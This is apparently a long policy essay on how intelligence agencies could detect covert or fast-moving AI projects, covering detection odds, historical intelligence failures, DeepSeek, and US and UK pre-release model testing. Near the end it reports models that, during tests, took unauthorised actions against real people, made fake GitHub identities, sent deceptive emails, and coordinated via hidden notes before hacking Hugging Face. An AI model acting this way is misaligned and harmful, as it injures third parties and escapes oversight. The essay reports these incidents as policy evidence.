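A secret AI project would be far smaller than that, and its government could vet and watch everyone involved. Baker and colleagues add that the workforce may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could reveal the project. They expect some workers to remain, such as managers and staff who maintain the data centres.

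An intelligence agency could intercept messages from the developer, the companies that run its data centres or the firms that supply its chips, and the less careful suppliers may be the easiest targets. Interception is also one of the few methods that could show what a project has achieved. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that the insights behind better algorithms can leak through conversations or a visible screen, which makes them harder to protect than model weights. RAND was writing about protecting such insights, but the same leaks would help an American agency listening to a foreign laboratory. A project could reduce the risk of interception by cutting its computers off from outside networks and keeping phones out of the building, but its staff would still have to order equipment and talk to suppliers.

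### Evidence from released models

Foreign agencies can test a released model like any other customer, which gives them a minimum estimate of what its developer can do. If the model performed much better than the developer's known chips could explain, that would suggest hidden compute, copying from a rival or better training methods, and the agencies could look for evidence of each.

Baker and colleagues suggest a similar check on how a company says it is using its chips. In their example, a major AI company would invite suspicion if it claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

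An agency might also notice if a developer that usually published a model every few months stopped. But the developer could have run into technical trouble or run out of money, so the pause would justify little more than a closer look.

### The odds of exposure

No one has published measured detection rates for AI projects, but a hypothetical example shows why several mediocre detection methods can work well together. Suppose an agency watches five channels, such as chip purchases, power use, satellite images, intercepts and human sources, and each has an independent 15% chance of exposing a project in any year.

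Each channel misses the project with probability 0.85, so the chance of exposure is:

- 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56% in one year
- 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80% in two years

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) similarly calculates that inspectors who tested one in every thousand security devices would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices.

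The example assumes that the channels are independent, but a government that moved its project to a military base, vetted the staff and banned phones would make several of them worse at once. If the five channels did no better than two independent ones, the chance of exposure would fall to 28% in one year and 48% in two. However, the example counts only channels that expose the project by themselves, and analysts can combine clues. A missing shipment of chips proves little, but it may help them decide where to point a satellite.

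The published figures for detection time are more like targets than estimates. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* sets a target of finding a covert site within about two years, because hidden compute loses value over time. It puts the combined rate of loss at about 0.49 a year, which gives a timescale of roughly two years (1 ÷ 0.49), after which the compute would be worth a little over a third of its original value. The paper then calculates how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding the site in that time. To match that, each of the five channels in the example would need a chance of about 26% a year of detecting the site.

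The paper also states that a rational government would take the risk only if the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty were less than the chance of escaping multiplied by the gain. If the chance of being caught were 80%, the gain would have to be more than four times the penalty. That would deter most cheating, but perhaps not by a government that expected transformative AI to give it a decisive military advantage. Without a treaty, there might be no agreed penalty.

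The AI Futures Project gives a more confident estimate in Plan A, its proposal for a joint American and Chinese system of AI regulation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments together could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress. Rodriguez and Cox, in their account of the plan, say that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The hidden remainder could still be large in absolute terms. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* cited a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection.

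These estimates assume that both governments open their chip companies' customer records and admit each other's inspectors. A spy agency working alone would have neither advantage. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, urged intelligence agencies in 2026 to "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which suggests it thought their existing methods were inadequate. A covert project would also need less time if better algorithms let it do more with each chip.

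### Fordow

One precedent is Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran secretly built inside a mountain near the city of Qom. American, British and French intelligence knew about it well before it was finished, and American officials later said they had followed the site for several years. In September 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, that it was building a new plant. American officials believed Iran had realised that the plant had been discovered. Days later, President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed the site publicly.

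Fordow, a plant hidden under rock with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, was discovered more than two years before it enriched any uranium. As with the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, the warning came early enough for governments to choose what to do about it. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

Fordow is a favourable example, because we know only about the hidden plants that were found. It was also easier to interpret than a data centre would be. A secret enrichment plant has few innocent explanations, while a building full of chips could be used for weather forecasting or online shopping. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes, since chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively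 few chips. This makes it seriously difficult to find a small research group. The problem is less serious when looking for a project to train and run the world's most capable models, because such a project needs far more chips.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers can divide a large training run among several data centres, as Google has done with its Gemini models. A government that wanted to hide a project could try the same thing with smaller sites, none of which would stand out in satellite images or electricity use. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could tolerate the loss of efficiency, so they have more confidence in tracking chips from the factory than in searching for secret buildings. They think a search might still work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

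Dividing the project does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and may increase that number because efficiency falls. Someone still has to buy or smuggle the chips, and every extra site needs builders, technicians, guards and a network connection to the others. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programmes and records of each chip's movements could still work even then.

Even so, without the power and satellite-image channels in the five-channel example, the chance of exposure within one year would fall from 56% to 39%, and within two years from 80% to 62%. Extra staff at extra sites might make up part of that drop. But the agency would no longer have satellite images, which it can collect without anyone's help, and would depend more on informers and intercepts. Recruiting a well-placed informer can take years, so the agency would have to start before it had much reason to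 suspect that the project existed.

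## The case that intelligence services would be surprised

By the summer of 1949 American analysts knew that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb. They knew the names of several German scientists who were helping, and the location of a plant that made uranium metal. The CIA historian Donald Steury recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) that on 24 August, five days before the first Soviet test, the analysts repeated their estimate that the first bomb would most probably appear in mid-1953.

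People who expect a similar surprise in AI can accept that a government would probably find a large foreign project. They argue that an agency could photograph every big data centre in a rival country and still badly misjudge what the models inside could do.

### From chips to capability

An intelligence service that knows how much compute a data centre holds could still misjudge its models, because training methods quickly become more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. It also estimates that algorithmic efficiency, the performance achieved with a given amount of compute, improves roughly twofold to sixfold a year. Measured in doublings, better algorithms, which satellite images cannot show, would account for between 30% and 53% of the combined growth.

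Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a wider range of estimates, from 3 to 60 times a year. Suppose that training a certain model takes 10,000 H100 chips today. Two years later, training an equally able model would take:

- 10,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 1,100 chips at the slowest rate
- 10,000 ÷ 60² ≈ 3 chips at the fastest rate

The second figure is based on a literal reading of the most extreme estimate. But even a tenfold annual improvement would bring the number down to 100, and an agency searching for 10,000-chip clusters would be looking for the wrong thing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a wide spread in progress at fixed training budgets, with gains of 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its capability scale and a median of about 0.4.

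Compute may still be a better guide than these ranges suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023: the move to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both produce larger gains at larger scale. If that pattern holds, a developer with few chips gains less from good methods than the averages imply, and counting chips remains a reasonable way to rule out small projects.

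It is a poor way to predict who will find the next good method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much hardware each had taken to develop. A group limited to eight H100s could have produced half of them. Eight H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 12 kilowatts, roughly as much as eleven American homes. Methods also spread through papers, departing staff and released models, so a developer can improve without discovering them itself.

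Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on only a few. A model that could do AI research might therefore speed up progress without any new construction, inside data centres that foreign analysts had already counted. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's faster progress in 2026, so an agency watching a Chinese company from outside might have missed a similar change. If the company kept the model for internal use, the agency could not test it either.

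### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, in January 2025. It claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January.

In The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*, Chip Usher, senior director for intelligence at the Special Competitive Studies Project, guessed that American agencies had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough, though he had not seen the secret reporting. Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director, said many American national security officials still saw China as a "smash-and-grab" thief of technology, when Chinese companies were doing real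 research of their own. Rick Ledgett, a former NSA deputy director, was more concerned that the Chinese government could read whatever people typed into DeepSeek's service.

Much of the evidence about DeepSeek had been public. According to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Chinese media had published admiring profiles of the company since 2023, including details of its pursuit of AGI. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Yet senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The article argues that intelligence agencies still devoted most of their resources to traditional threats, and that analysts had to get through heavy bureaucracy before they could consult American companies.

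Better access to those companies might not have prevented the surprise. Before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI told senior officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to the company's Katrina Mulligan. DeepSeek appeared five months later, The Washington Times (2025) reported. OpenAI had estimated its lead correctly but had not expected a Chinese company to be the first to catch up.

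In June 2026, seventeen months after R1, Chinese and Japanese models were still catching up faster than the agencies had anticipated, according to the officials who spoke to Axios. If the officials were right, the agencies had not fully corrected their forecasts after R1, even for developers that released their models openly.

### Failure to collect

Warning can fail because an agency does not collect the evidence, does not interpret the evidence it has, or does not convince the people who could act on it.

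The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a very large project can stay mostly hidden. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that it employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities. Many of these also made medicines or veterinary products, and they showed few outward signs of weapons work. The KGB spied constantly on the staff, few of whom knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute. In 1969 the CIA thought that the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons. Two years later the Soviet leadership ordered a major new programme based on modern biotechnology.

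Some evidence did get out. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and by March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet informants. But the first senior insider to defect, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major research institute, did not do so until October 1989. Ken Alibek, deputy director of the programme's civilian arm, Biopreparat, followed in 1992, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation.

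President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the Soviet biological weapons programme had violated the treaty banning such weapons. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call American intelligence on it during the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) notes that public knowledge of the programme still comes from scientists and administrators who worked in it.

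A frontier AI project would be easier to find than the Soviet biological weapons programme, because it would need 150 megawatts of power and biological laboratories do not. But the Soviet case weakens the argument that a big workforce is bound to leak. The modern programme ran for 18 years before its first high-level defection, even though its staff was many times larger than the hundreds or few thousand specialists who build frontier models. A commercial laboratory whose researchers publish papers and change employers would probably leak much sooner, but a state project in a closed city might not.

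### Failure to interpret

The CIA's analysts had an important clue about the Soviet bomb and discounted it. Soviet secrecy had cut off direct evidence of the programme's progress, so the analysts inferred it from what the programme needed. Uranium looked like the tightest constraint because the Soviet Union had no known high-grade ore, and Western governments were buying up foreign supplies and restricting equipment exports.

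In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore. By mid-January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal, while the entire United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. The analysts noticed the discrepancy, but they trusted the geological surveys and concluded that the ore could not exist. The Soviet Union was in fact mining usable deposits in the Urals. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* adds that CIA analysts repeated their mid-1953 estimate for the first Soviet bomb after the test had taken place, three days before President Truman announced it.

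An AI analyst could easily make the same mistake with chips. An analyst who believes that export controls have left China short of compute has a respectable reason, based on something measurable, to dismiss reports of a Chinese breakthrough. The analyst would do better to treat those reports as a reason to recheck the chip estimate, especially since estimates of smuggling vary widely.

American intelligence failed to foresee India's nuclear tests of May 1998 because of both poor collection and poor interpretation. It had spotted test preparations in 1995 and 1996, and American diplomacy had probably prevented a test. But the diplomacy also gave India clues about what the Americans could see. According to Clark (2021), Indian crews in 1998 worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its previous parking spots by dawn. They hid the shafts under camouflage netting and used code words on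 the radio. Scientists travelled to the site in small groups under false identities.

Admiral David Jeremiah, who investigated the failure for the CIA's director, blamed Indian secrecy and American shortcomings about equally. In the CIA (1998) transcript of his press conference, he said officials had expected India's new governing party, the BJP, to behave like a Western party and quietly drop its campaign positions. The agencies had one analyst regularly assigned to the subject. When Jeremiah had ten analysts review the old material for five days, they could piece together signs that something might be happening, though he cautioned that hindsight made this easier.

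The agencies made the opposite error over Iraq. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that its programme was far more advanced than any intelligence organisation had thought. President George W. Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. Its *Case Study* of Iraq traces how this discovery shaped later estimates.

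In October 2002 the agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had mobile biological weapons plants and probably had chemical stockpiles. Analysts had begun with a reasonable suspicion but came to presume it was true, so they in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes with the same dimensions and material as those in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Most agencies decided that the tubes were for enriching uranium and dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. Nearly all the information on mobile biological plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

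Agencies that underestimated Chinese AI in 2025 and again in 2026 have a similar reason to overcorrect. If they assumed from the start that a secret project existed, they could interpret a weather-forecasting centre as a cover for it and a developer's silence as concealment.

A shortage of specialists makes both kinds of error more likely. The WMD Commission's *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response* described this problem in biology. An analyst studying a foreign nuclear programme could consult thousands of Americans who had worked on nuclear weapons, but the United States had ended its own offensive biological programme 35 years earlier. The commission also found that agencies consulted too few outside scientists. One senior CIA official predicted that "five years from now we will know even less" about the biological threat. In AI the experts exist, but most people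 who have trained a frontier model work for a handful of companies. Technical training would not fully solve the problem, though. The CIA's atomic analysts were physicists and engineers, and Steury suggests that their background may have led them to favour hard data over informants' reports.

### Failure to be believed

In a monograph for the National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) treats persuasion as one of the four functions of warning and argues that an agency must perform all four. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) gives the example of COVID-19. Governments had received many warnings of a pandemic, but decision-makers were busy with current events and did not focus on something that seemed unlikely.

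Pakistani politicians said they had explicitly warned the United States before India's 1998 tests. When a reporter asked Jeremiah about this, he replied that Pakistan had been giving such warnings since about 1974. American officials therefore had little reason to treat the latest one differently.

Officials can also believe an assessment too readily when agencies leave out their doubts. Some people in the intelligence community seriously doubted the source known as Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in 2003, but nobody told Powell. The WMD Commission also criticised the President's Daily Brief because its short articles left little room to explain uncertainty, and because a series of reports from the same source could look like independent confirmation.

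A warning about transformative AI would be hard to make persuasive. Experts disagree by decades about when the technology will arrive, and many of the best-informed people work for companies with a financial interest in the government's response.

### Why a good indicator can still mislead

Officials might also have sound statistical reasons to doubt an alarm. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that in any given year there is a 2% chance that a foreign project is close to transformative AI. An agency watches for a warning sign, such as leading researchers disappearing from public life. The sign appears in 90% of the years when a project is close and in 5% of the years when none is. In 1,000 such years:

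- A project is close in 20 years, and the sign appears in 18 of them.
- No project is close in 980 years, and the sign appears in 49 of them.

The sign appears 67 times and is right 18 times, so any one alarm has about a 27% chance of being right. The sign is a good indicator, but true cases are so rare that false alarms outnumber them.

The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. An official who began with a 20% chance would raise it to about 82% after the same alarm. Two officials could read the same report, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to act, and forecasts in late 2026 differed enough to cause this.

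An agency would also track more than one indicator. If it tracked 12 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm that year (1 − 0.95¹²). A president who had seen several false alarms might discount the next warning, as American officials did with Pakistan's warnings.

### How much warning a government needs

The first reply is that a government may not need a precise date. American officials in 1949 knew that a Soviet bomb was coming and could have planned for an early one. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that policymakers have often foreseen the trends behind a crisis but failed to plan for the most difficult outcomes. A 27% chance that a rival is close would be a weak basis for sabotage or for seizing companies, but it would justify better security for model weights or more testing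 of foreign models, since these measures would be useful even if the alarm were false.

Partial warning is also useful only if the government can act on it effectively. Jeremiah doubted that better intelligence would have let the United States stop the 1998 nuclear tests, because India's new government was determined to go ahead.

Combining indicators can help a great deal. In the illustration, a second, independent sign with the same error rates would raise the chance that a project was close from 27% to about 87%. Chip purchases and the movements of researchers might be nearly independent signs, because different people would have to hide them. But two reports that trace back to one informant should count as one, and analysts may not know that they share a source.

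AI could also help with interpretation. Jeremiah said a lot of collected material ended up "on the cutting room floor" because the agencies had too few people to examine it. A language model could have read the Chinese profiles of DeepSeek in 2023 and flagged the company for an analyst. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) found that no AI system could yet predict geopolitical crises reliably, but expected AI to improve warning by tracking more indicators and setting out possible outcomes. Models have improved greatly since then, so the agencies may already be benefiting somewhat. AI would do more to prevent another surprise like DeepSeek than to expose a project like the Soviet biological programme, on which the agencies had little material for a model to read.

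## What a government can see inside its own AI companies

American agencies may intercept a Chinese AI developer's messages, recruit its engineers and break into its servers, but they mostly have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for information. Although the evidence about American companies is much closer to hand, American law limits how the agencies may collect it, and the companies control most of what officials see before a model's release.

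### The limits on spying at home

When Congress created the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947, it denied the agency police powers, subpoena powers and internal security functions. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, limits what all the intelligence agencies may collect about "United States persons". The term covers any company incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls it, so Anthropic has much the same protection under the order as a citizen. The CIA and the NSA may gather some foreign intelligence inside the country, but not to learn about the domestic activities of United States persons, which include the progress of an American company's research in San Francisco.

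Surveillance law adds a second barrier. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government usually has to convince a special court that the target of a domestic wiretap is probably a foreign power or its agent. Congress loosened the rules for foreigners abroad in 2008, but it barred agencies from using the new power to target Americans. The FBI can also seek a criminal warrant, but that requires probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime, and training a very capable model is not a crime. If the FBI already suspected an employee of spying for China, it could watch that person and might learn a good deal about the company's models in the process.

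Reagan's order does let agencies collect information that is public or that a company agrees to share. Congress can also require American companies to report on their work, a power the government lacks abroad, but it has passed no such law for frontier AI. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then the government has relied mainly on companies agreeing to share information.

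### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Section 3 sets up the present arrangement in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
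2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It may also help officials choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
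4. A final clause, 3(c), provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The order counts the 30-day window back from the release to partners, though news reports often count it back from public release. If a company gave its partners a model a month before the public, the government could have it about 60 days before the public did. It could also have much less time, since 30 days is a maximum. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

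Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company that "can decline the program" cannot refuse the designation. He is right about released models, but the NSA would normally need the company's help to test an unreleased model, which is on the company's servers. A company that disagreed with a designation could not use the order to challenge it in court, because section 5 creates no enforceable rights.

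### The framework since August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). On 4 August, officials presented the framework to a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies present agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

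Officials did not let people at the briefings photograph the White House framework for testing AI models, and did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. What the public knows about it therefore comes from people who attended the briefings, some of whom are relying on memory.

Those people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August that a covered model had to be closed (its developer keeps the weights private), be state of the art and pose a national security risk. The framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. "National security risk" could cover more than hacking, the only ability the order's classified tests measure. Several offices would review each model in a high-security environment that logged everyone's access. By September the definition was no clearer,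 and one source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting that it amounted to the government telling companies, "you know what I mean".

It is also unclear which companies take part. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing Meta in June to join the reviews that OpenAI, Google and others had already accepted. OpenAI worked with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a cyber model that month, but both did so before the framework existed. In Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not name the companies involved or say whether any had supplied an unreleased system. The article added that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational.

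The voluntary scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Companies had seen the administration restrict access to Anthropic's newest models in June, which gave them a reason to take part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that smaller developers might not opt in because they hadn't been told enough about the scheme.

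### The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Before June, a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), led the government's model testing. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By spring 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards so it could test for dangerous abilities.

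CAISI also leads a task force on AI and national security that covers nuclear, chemical and biological risks as well as hacking. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA among the task force's founding members.

Trump's order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models matter, left NIST as one of the bodies to consult, and did not mention CAISI. While the White House was working out the order, CAISI was told to take down an announcement of new testing agreements, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Officials then told it to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

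Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter on 26 June to let CAISI keep testing alongside the NSA and publish what it could (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had published comparisons of Chinese and American models. These were among the few government assessments of a rival's AI that outsiders could check.

CAISI has kept working. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that CAISI researchers helped test new safeguards for one of the restricted models. The NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June guide from Horizon, a group that places technical experts in government. The NSA makes the formal decision about hacking ability, while CAISI has the older agreements with companies and wider experience of other dangers. Section 3 gives neither body the job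 of measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Contracts, state laws and whistleblowers

Governments can also learn about a company's models by using them under contract. Defense One cited a New York Times report that the NSA was using a version of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that uses a model this heavily will learn its strengths well, but it would not normally learn from the contract what the company is training next. It can also lose access, as parts of the NSA did with Mythos 5 during the June dispute.

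California requires more disclosure than the federal government does. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. State officials may pass incident reports to the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

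California's law comes closer than any other U.S. law to letting a government see internal deployment, but the information it provides is limited. The companies write the summaries themselves. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a company whose research had doubled in speed might have nothing to report.

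Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out. The Californian act gives special protection to employees who tell state or federal authorities about a serious danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who noticed that AI was doing most of the work on the next model would have to rely on more general laws, which mainly protect reports of lawbreaking.

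### British access

The UK's AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced government testers in the world, but it too depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The decision worried people in the institute and the wider British government.

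The institute's earlier work shows what Britain stood to lose. In July, the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off some of their cyber safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintained real software. The institute could not fully explain why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets.

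The American framework might eventually help Britain if Washington counted allies as trusted partners. Officials had not decided whether any foreign government would qualify, according to Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### Internal use before release

Section 3 lets the government examine a nearly finished model's hacking ability shortly before outsiders get the model. If a company's AI had begun to speed up the company's research, the company would probably notice months earlier, while its staff were using the model internally.

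Officials widened the gap in August by encouraging companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That makes sense for a cyber test, because an early version may behave differently from the one attackers will get, but it is a poor way to get early warning. Suppose a company starts using a model internally on 1 January and plans to give it to partners on 1 July. Under the 30-day window, the government would get access on 1 June at the earliest, after five months of internal use. If the model had doubled the pace of research, as METR estimated for Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, the company would already have made about ten months of progress at the old rate. If the company never released the model, the government would not get access under the window at all.

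The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much can happen before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked into the platform during a security evaluation that involved an unreleased model. OpenAI's researchers later traced the events back to early May, when agents struggling with their assigned tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. This all happened on OpenAI's own systems before the break-in, and section 3 would not have required the company to tell anyone. Axios found that the August framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models, and that existing state laws did not cover this case either.

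Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cyber security months before the hack. The public learned of those concerns in late September, from emails the newspaper had seen.

The cyber tests could still give some indirect warning. A model that can find and exploit flaws in complex software is probably good at other programming, including the kind that AI research requires. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its Astra model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. That result would give an official good reason to ask what else Astra could do. But officials cannot tell from a hacking score how fast a company's research is moving. METR's estimate for Anthropic depended on the company's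 internal data and staff, whereas section 3 provides access only to models.

Axios' sources said that under the framework, employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, which Nolan takes to mean the company's own staff. If so, the review could interrupt internal use for up to a month, but officials would not learn from it what the model had done before then.

Much of the missing evidence already exists in company records. OpenAI says it monitors Astra for risky actions whenever it works as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Duball reports that by 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a White House commitment to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended). The commitment also includes independent audits and a board committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally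 binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. Officials could close much of the gap without spying by asking for these monitoring records and the companies' own measurements of research speed.

### Objections to a larger intelligence role

Many critics of the present arrangement object to its secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not know the criteria, the companies involved or the trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more specifically that no outsider can catch a mistake, because the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it.

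Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who had seen them could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not apply to the framework's definitions and procedures, which the order did not classify. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which does little to explain why they are being withheld. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently while cleared agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The research centres are financially independent of AI companies but depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

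The civil liberties objection has a long history. A Senate investigation led by Frank Church in 1975 and 1976 found that the CIA had kept files on thousands of American anti-war activists and that the NSA had obtained copies of millions of telegrams. AI companies now store the private conversations of huge numbers of people, and an agency with a regular presence at those companies might be tempted to use them. Testers need only the model, not these conversations. Kosiba has also promised that people will check the NSA's use of AI for compliance with surveillance law. A published ban on collecting user data would make that promise much easier to believe than an unpublished framework does.

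The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It wants powerful hacking tools for its own operations, so it might prefer that others not have access to a model that provides them. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, argues that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". OpenAI has also argued for civilian evaluation. The NSA's defenders can reply that few civilian testers know as much about attacking networks. Budd's proposal to have the NSA and CAISI work together would keep that expertise without relying on it alone.

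Political pressure may be the hardest problem. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on military use of its models, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. After this dispute, a company might hesitate to give officials its most sensitive research data. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become expectations, so refusing to take part could have consequences even though the order imposes no penalty.

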